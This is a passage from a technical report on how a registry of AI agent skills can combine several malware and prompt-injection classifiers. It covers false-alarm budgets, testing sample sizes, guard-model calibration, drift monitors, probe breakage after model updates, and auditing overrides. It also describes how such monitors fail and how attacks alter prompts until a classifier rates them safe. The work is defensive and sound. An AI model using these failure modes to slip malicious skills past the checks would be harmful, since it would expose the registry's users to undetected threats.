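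The third row keeps nearly all of the override's benefit with about a fortieth of its false blocks. The last row has fewer errors of both kinds than the override, but it requires 96,000 reviews, which is practical only if a model does them. These results are probably too optimistic, because skills that the classifiers disagree on are likely to be harder for the reviewer too.

A registry can also require more confidence to clear a flag than to confirm it, as Liu and colleagues did with their 0.8 threshold. The override condition can be used to set this requirement. Suppose that only one scanner can recognise a certain kind of attack, and that after it raises a critical flag the probability of a threat is 29%. If a missed threat is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, a reviewer's all-clear justifies releasing the skill only if its likelihood ratio is below 1/400. A reviewer that passes 99%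 of harmless skills would therefore have to clear fewer than about one threat in 400.

That is hard to achieve and to verify. To be 95% confident of such a low rate, a registry would need to test the reviewer on about 1,200 confirmed threats and find no wrong clearances. Two reviewers who each wrongly cleared 4% of threats would be good enough if their errors were independent, because both would clear only 0.16%. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.4, both would clear 1.7%, about seven times the acceptable rate.

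A second opinion is much more useful when it brings new evidence. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) demonstrates a workflow built on this idea. Two scanners look for weaknesses in code, a specialist agent examines each finding, and a separate validator judges it again. If the specialist says a missing fact could change the judgement, the validator can't clear the finding by disagreeing. Ordinary program code keeps the missing fact on record, and the finding stays marked "needs review".

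In one case, a program used another service to verify a user's login token, then read the token without checking its signature itself. The agents couldn't see that service's code, so the finding stayed open. In another, the scanner reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The validator dismissed this because the program accepted only digits as input. That is a good reason to clear a finding, since anyone can check it in the code.

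Of ten findings, the workflow confirmed six, dismissed two and left two open. OpenAI presents this as a demonstration on five files from deliberately vulnerable projects, so it doesn't measure how often the validator would be wrong. The specialists and the validator use the same model by default, so they could share a blind spot. The safeguard also does nothing if the specialist fails to notice that a fact is missing.

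Human sign-off can catch some of these errors, but requiring it for every clearance would take a lot of time. In the third row of the table, the reviewer would clear about 4,900 skills, and a person who spent 15 minutes checking each one would need more than 1,200 hours. A registry could reserve human approval for flags from scanners that detect something the others can't, and for skills that could do the most damage. The person should see the original finding and the relevant code, because someone who reads only the model's explanation may repeat its mistake.

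While any of these reviews is under way, the registry can keep the skill on a provisional hold. In the May version of its policy, ClawHub kept new uploads pending until the language-model review finished. A hold prevents a slow or crashed reviewer from releasing a threat, though it doesn't make the reviewer more accurate. It also delays harmless developers, so the registry needs enough reviewing capacity to keep the queue short. A clearance should apply only to the exact files that the reviewer examined. Otherwise, an attacker could get a harmless version approved and then replace it with a malicious one.

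## How should the override be set and checked?

A registry that lets critical flags block skills, or hold them for review, has to control how often its classifiers raise such flags wrongly. It can choose a total, say 0.5% of harmless skills, and divide this false-alarm budget among the classifiers. Out of a million harmless skills, about 5,000 could then draw a critical flag. Two standard formulas give the share for each of five classifiers:

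```
Bonferroni: 0.005 / 5              = 0.1%
Šidák:      1 − (1 − 0.005)^(1/5)  = 0.1002%
```

The any-flag rule's false positive rate is at most the sum of the classifiers' separate rates. Bonferroni's method uses this limit to keep the combined rate within the budget, however the errors overlap.

Šidák's method assumes that the classifiers are independent. It sets the any-flag formula, 1 − (1 − *a*)⁵, equal to 0.005 and solves for each classifier's share *a*. This allows each classifier only two more flags per million harmless skills, which hardly justifies assuming independence when real classifiers are not independent.

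The shares needn't be equal. A registry could give 0.3% to the only scanner that runs a skill's code and 0.05% to each of the other four. The budget covers only critical flags, so majorities of lesser flags need a separate allowance. With the correlation of 0.4 assumed earlier, such majorities would cause most of the override's false blocks.

### How much testing the budget needs

If a classifier's true rate of false critical flags is *p*, the chance of seeing none on *n* harmless skills is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 skills. A registry that tests 3,000 harmless skills and sees no critical flags can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If any false critical flags appear, the registry needs a larger test to support the same conclusion.

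| False critical flags in the test | Harmless skills needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

Many good classifiers would fail the small test of 3,000 skills. A classifier whose true rate of false critical flags is 0.05%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of raising none in that test. With 20,000 skills, the registry could accept up to 12 false critical flags, and the same classifier would pass 79% of the time.

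To be 95% confident about all five classifiers at once, the registry can also divide the remaining 5% of doubt by five. It then needs about 4,600 harmless skills without a critical flag, but it can test all five classifiers on the same ones. Checking only the combined rate takes about 600 harmless skills. If none of the five classifiers raises a critical flag on them, the combined rate is probably below 0.5%, although this doesn't show how each classifier performs.

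The test skills should resemble what developers upload, because thresholds that work for ordinary skills can fail for security tools. Someone also has to check each critical flag by hand, because a random sample can include real threats, and correct flags on those would otherwise count as false alarms. If 0.3% of skills are threats, a random sample of 3,000 contains about nine.

### Making "critical" mean the same thing

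A score of 0.9 from one classifier may be weaker evidence than 0.6 from another. A registry can avoid comparing raw scores by setting each classifier's critical threshold at the score that only 0.1% of harmless skills reach. With 10,000 harmless skills, that is the tenth-highest score. The registry should then check the rate on new harmless skills, because the threshold was chosen to produce 0.1% on the original ones.

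Researchers already compare detectors at the same false positive rate. *RS-Del* (2023) adjusted malware detectors to a rate of 0.5%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set the thresholds of three prompt injection detectors so that each would flag 1% of harmless texts. Prompt injection is text containing instructions meant to hijack a model.

Critical flags from scanners with the same false positive rate can differ in strength as evidence. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a scanner that rates 40% of threats critical has a likelihood ratio of 400, while one that rates 2% of them critical has a ratio of 20. A registry with enough confirmed threats can instead convert each score into a probability of a threat, using that score's likelihood ratio. *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (2015) does this for a malware detector, using the base rate and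 the distribution of scores among threats and among harmless files.

Neither method works for a scanner that returns only a label, but the registry can still choose which of the scanner's findings may override the majority. In the library of research skills, three rules produced most of the false critical findings, so a registry could count those three as lesser flags and let the rest override. A separate model could also estimate how likely each verdict is to be correct, which *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests on several guard models. If "critical" refers to potential harm, the registry also needs its own list of qualifying harms, such as stealing passwords.

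### Can guard models' confidence be trusted?

A simpler rule would treat every flag with a reported confidence above, say, 95% as critical. That requires the classifier to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight.

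*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 13 guard models on seven benchmarks. The average error ranged from 8.8 percentage points, for the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, to 25.8. The table shows five of the models.

| Guard model | Average error | Best benchmark | Worst benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 1.9 | 16.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.5 | 26.6 |
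| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 2.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8 | 3.3 | 65.4 |

So a guard model can be well calibrated on one kind of text and badly calibrated on another. Granite Guardian's 65-point error was on harmless prompts that look dangerous, which are a likely source of false critical flags. Good detection doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but eighth for calibration.

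A low calibration error averaged over all texts can hide poor calibration on attacks. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) report that the detectors in *Confidently Wrong* were poorly calibrated on attacks. Threats also make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of a registry. If a classifier's 99% confidence is accurate on a benchmark where half the items are threats, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 99. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the same flag means a 9% chance of a threat.

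Developers can improve a classifier's calibration. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), rescaling all of the label-only guard model's scores with one fitted constant reduced its calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that retraining Llama Guard models cut their calibration error by 35% to 40% on one benchmark. *UniGuard* (2026) penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence in training, because a system can send an uncertain verdict to a person.

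A threshold set by the share of harmless skills that reach it doesn't depend on calibration, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order, but it does need the scores to differ. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a guard model that reasons before answering gave 99.8% of texts a score of almost exactly zero or one. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. If 1% of harmless skills share the top score, no threshold can flag only a tenth of them, so the classifier can't meet a 0.1% allowance.

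### Auditing each classifier

A registry can measure what one classifier's override contributes by replaying past verdicts with that classifier's critical flags counted as ordinary ones. Any previously blocked skill that passes in the replay was stopped only by that override, correctly if the skill was a threat and wrongly if it was harmless.

In the running example, with a million skills and 1,000 threats, removing one classifier's override would let through 5.8 more threats and prevent 993 false blocks. The registry should therefore keep this override if a missed threat is more than about 172 times as bad as a false block.

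Counting only the threats that no other classifier flagged would attribute just a ninth of those 5.8 to the override. In the other cases, one other classifier had raised a lesser flag, which wasn't enough for a majority.

Auditing each classifier's override separately understates how many threats the overrides catch together. Five separate audits would attribute about 29 caught threats to the overrides, but removing all five at once would increase missed threats by 42. When two classifiers both rate a threat critical, removing either override alone leaves the threat blocked, so neither audit counts it. Two scanners built on the same model could both look useless for this reason. A registry should therefore withdraw one override at a time and repeat the audit after each withdrawal.

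Small samples make the audit unreliable. With 200 confirmed threats, the replay would on average find about one that depended on a given classifier's override, and nearly a third of the time it would find none. Finding none isn't enough reason to withdraw an override from a scanner for rare but very harmful attacks.

Auditors also need to know which skills were really threats. They can't use the majority's verdict to decide this, because every threat that only the override caught would count as a false alarm. Relying on the majority can also hide false alarms. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) estimated that Kaspersky's detector wrongly flagged 18.6% of harmless files, and found that majority voting could greatly underestimate this rate.

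Studies of malware detectors offer two comparisons. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) fixed every detector's false positive rate at 5%, then tested each one on the files that another had misclassified, and no detector dominated another. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) defines a group's false positive rate as the share of harmless files that at least one member flags. It also cites a test in which about a quarter of antivirus tools flagged more than 70% of harmless files whose code had been obscured, and such tools catch many threats because they flag so many files.

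All these comparisons require a verdict from every classifier. The procedure at the start of the report stops at the first critical flag, so nobody learns what the remaining classifiers would have returned. A registry that audits its classifiers should let all of them finish, at least on a random sample.

### Watching for changes in the data

The mix of uploads can change after a classifier has passed every test. Leong tested monitors meant to detect such changes by comparing a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. Each monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores exceeds a threshold.

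In each of 800 tests, a stream of harmless prompts changed to mostly harmful ones, such as reworded requests or known jailbreaks. The monitors eventually raised an alarm in every test, but 106 tests failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on a matching stream that stayed harmless. The other 694 (87%) counted as detections. With the shorter window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

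These monitors detect changes in the data, not individual threats. In a simulation, the shorter-window monitor detected at least 80% of cases only once a fifth of the traffic had changed, so it would miss a registry's threats doubling from one to two in 1,000. An alarm doesn't show that a classifier has become less accurate. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, one monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting its threshold on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

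In a separate experiment on individual threats, Leong used 49 prompts that an attack had altered until one classifier scored them as safe. Other classifiers scored the same prompts, and the system raised an alarm if any of these classifiers disagreed strongly enough with the first.

| Additional classifiers | Altered prompts detected, of 49 | False alarms if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Best one | 46 | 5% |
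| Best two | 48 | 9.8% |
| All three | 48 | 14.3% |

The last column results from the thresholds, each set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean prompts. Leong cautions that the thresholds weren't adjusted for the number of classifiers, so the gains from adding classifiers are upper bounds. Keeping the combined false-alarm rate at 5% would limit each of the three classifiers to about 1.7%, and they might then detect fewer attacks. The third classifier added no detections even without this adjustment, so it would have failed an audit on these 49 prompts.

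### Withdrawing and restoring an override

A model update is the clearest reason to suspend an override. Shire and Kim studied linear probes, which read a language model's internal activations, across 16 pairs of public model versions. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to the other version in the pair without changing the probe or threshold.

The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test it fell by about 95%, but the probe also caught only 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so checking the ranking alone revealed no problem. A critical threshold could be even more fragile, because allowing only 0.1% false positives means setting it further out among the extreme scores. In the worst-affected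 test, the false positive rate rose about 17-fold with a threshold set to allow 1%, but only fivefold with one set to allow 5%.

After any update to a classifier, a registry should therefore repeat the tests, and until then it should hold skills for review instead of blocking them. It can do the first test without new labels by rescoring a stored set of harmless skills. Shire and Kim brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine tests of their first series by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. The classifier may catch fewer known threats at the new threshold, so the registry also needs to retest it on them.

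Between updates, the registry can check whether a classifier's rate of critical flags has doubled or halved, the cut-off that Shire and Kim chose for a damaged probe. It can run this check on 10,000 stored harmless skills that were not used to set the threshold. A classifier at its 0.1% limit would raise about ten critical flags on them, and 20 or more only 0.3% of the time. A classifier whose rate had doubled would raise 20 or more about half the time, and one whose rate had tripled would do so 98% of the time. Using stored skills prevents the registry from mistaking a wave of real attacks for a faulty classifier.

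An audit can also justify withdrawing an override that causes too many false blocks for each additional threat it catches, given the relative harm of a false block and a missed threat. But a few recurring false alarms may not justify withdrawal. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 harmless Office documents that successive versions of a malware detector kept flagging. Raising the threshold enough to clear them would have let almost every file through. A registry could instead exempt those exact files and leave the override in place.

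To regain its override, a classifier should pass the original test on fresh harmless skills and show that it still catches the threats that justified the override. Until it passes, its critical flags can count as ordinary votes or send skills to review. The registry should also limit repeated attempts, because a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless skills as critical has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-skill test on one try, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five.
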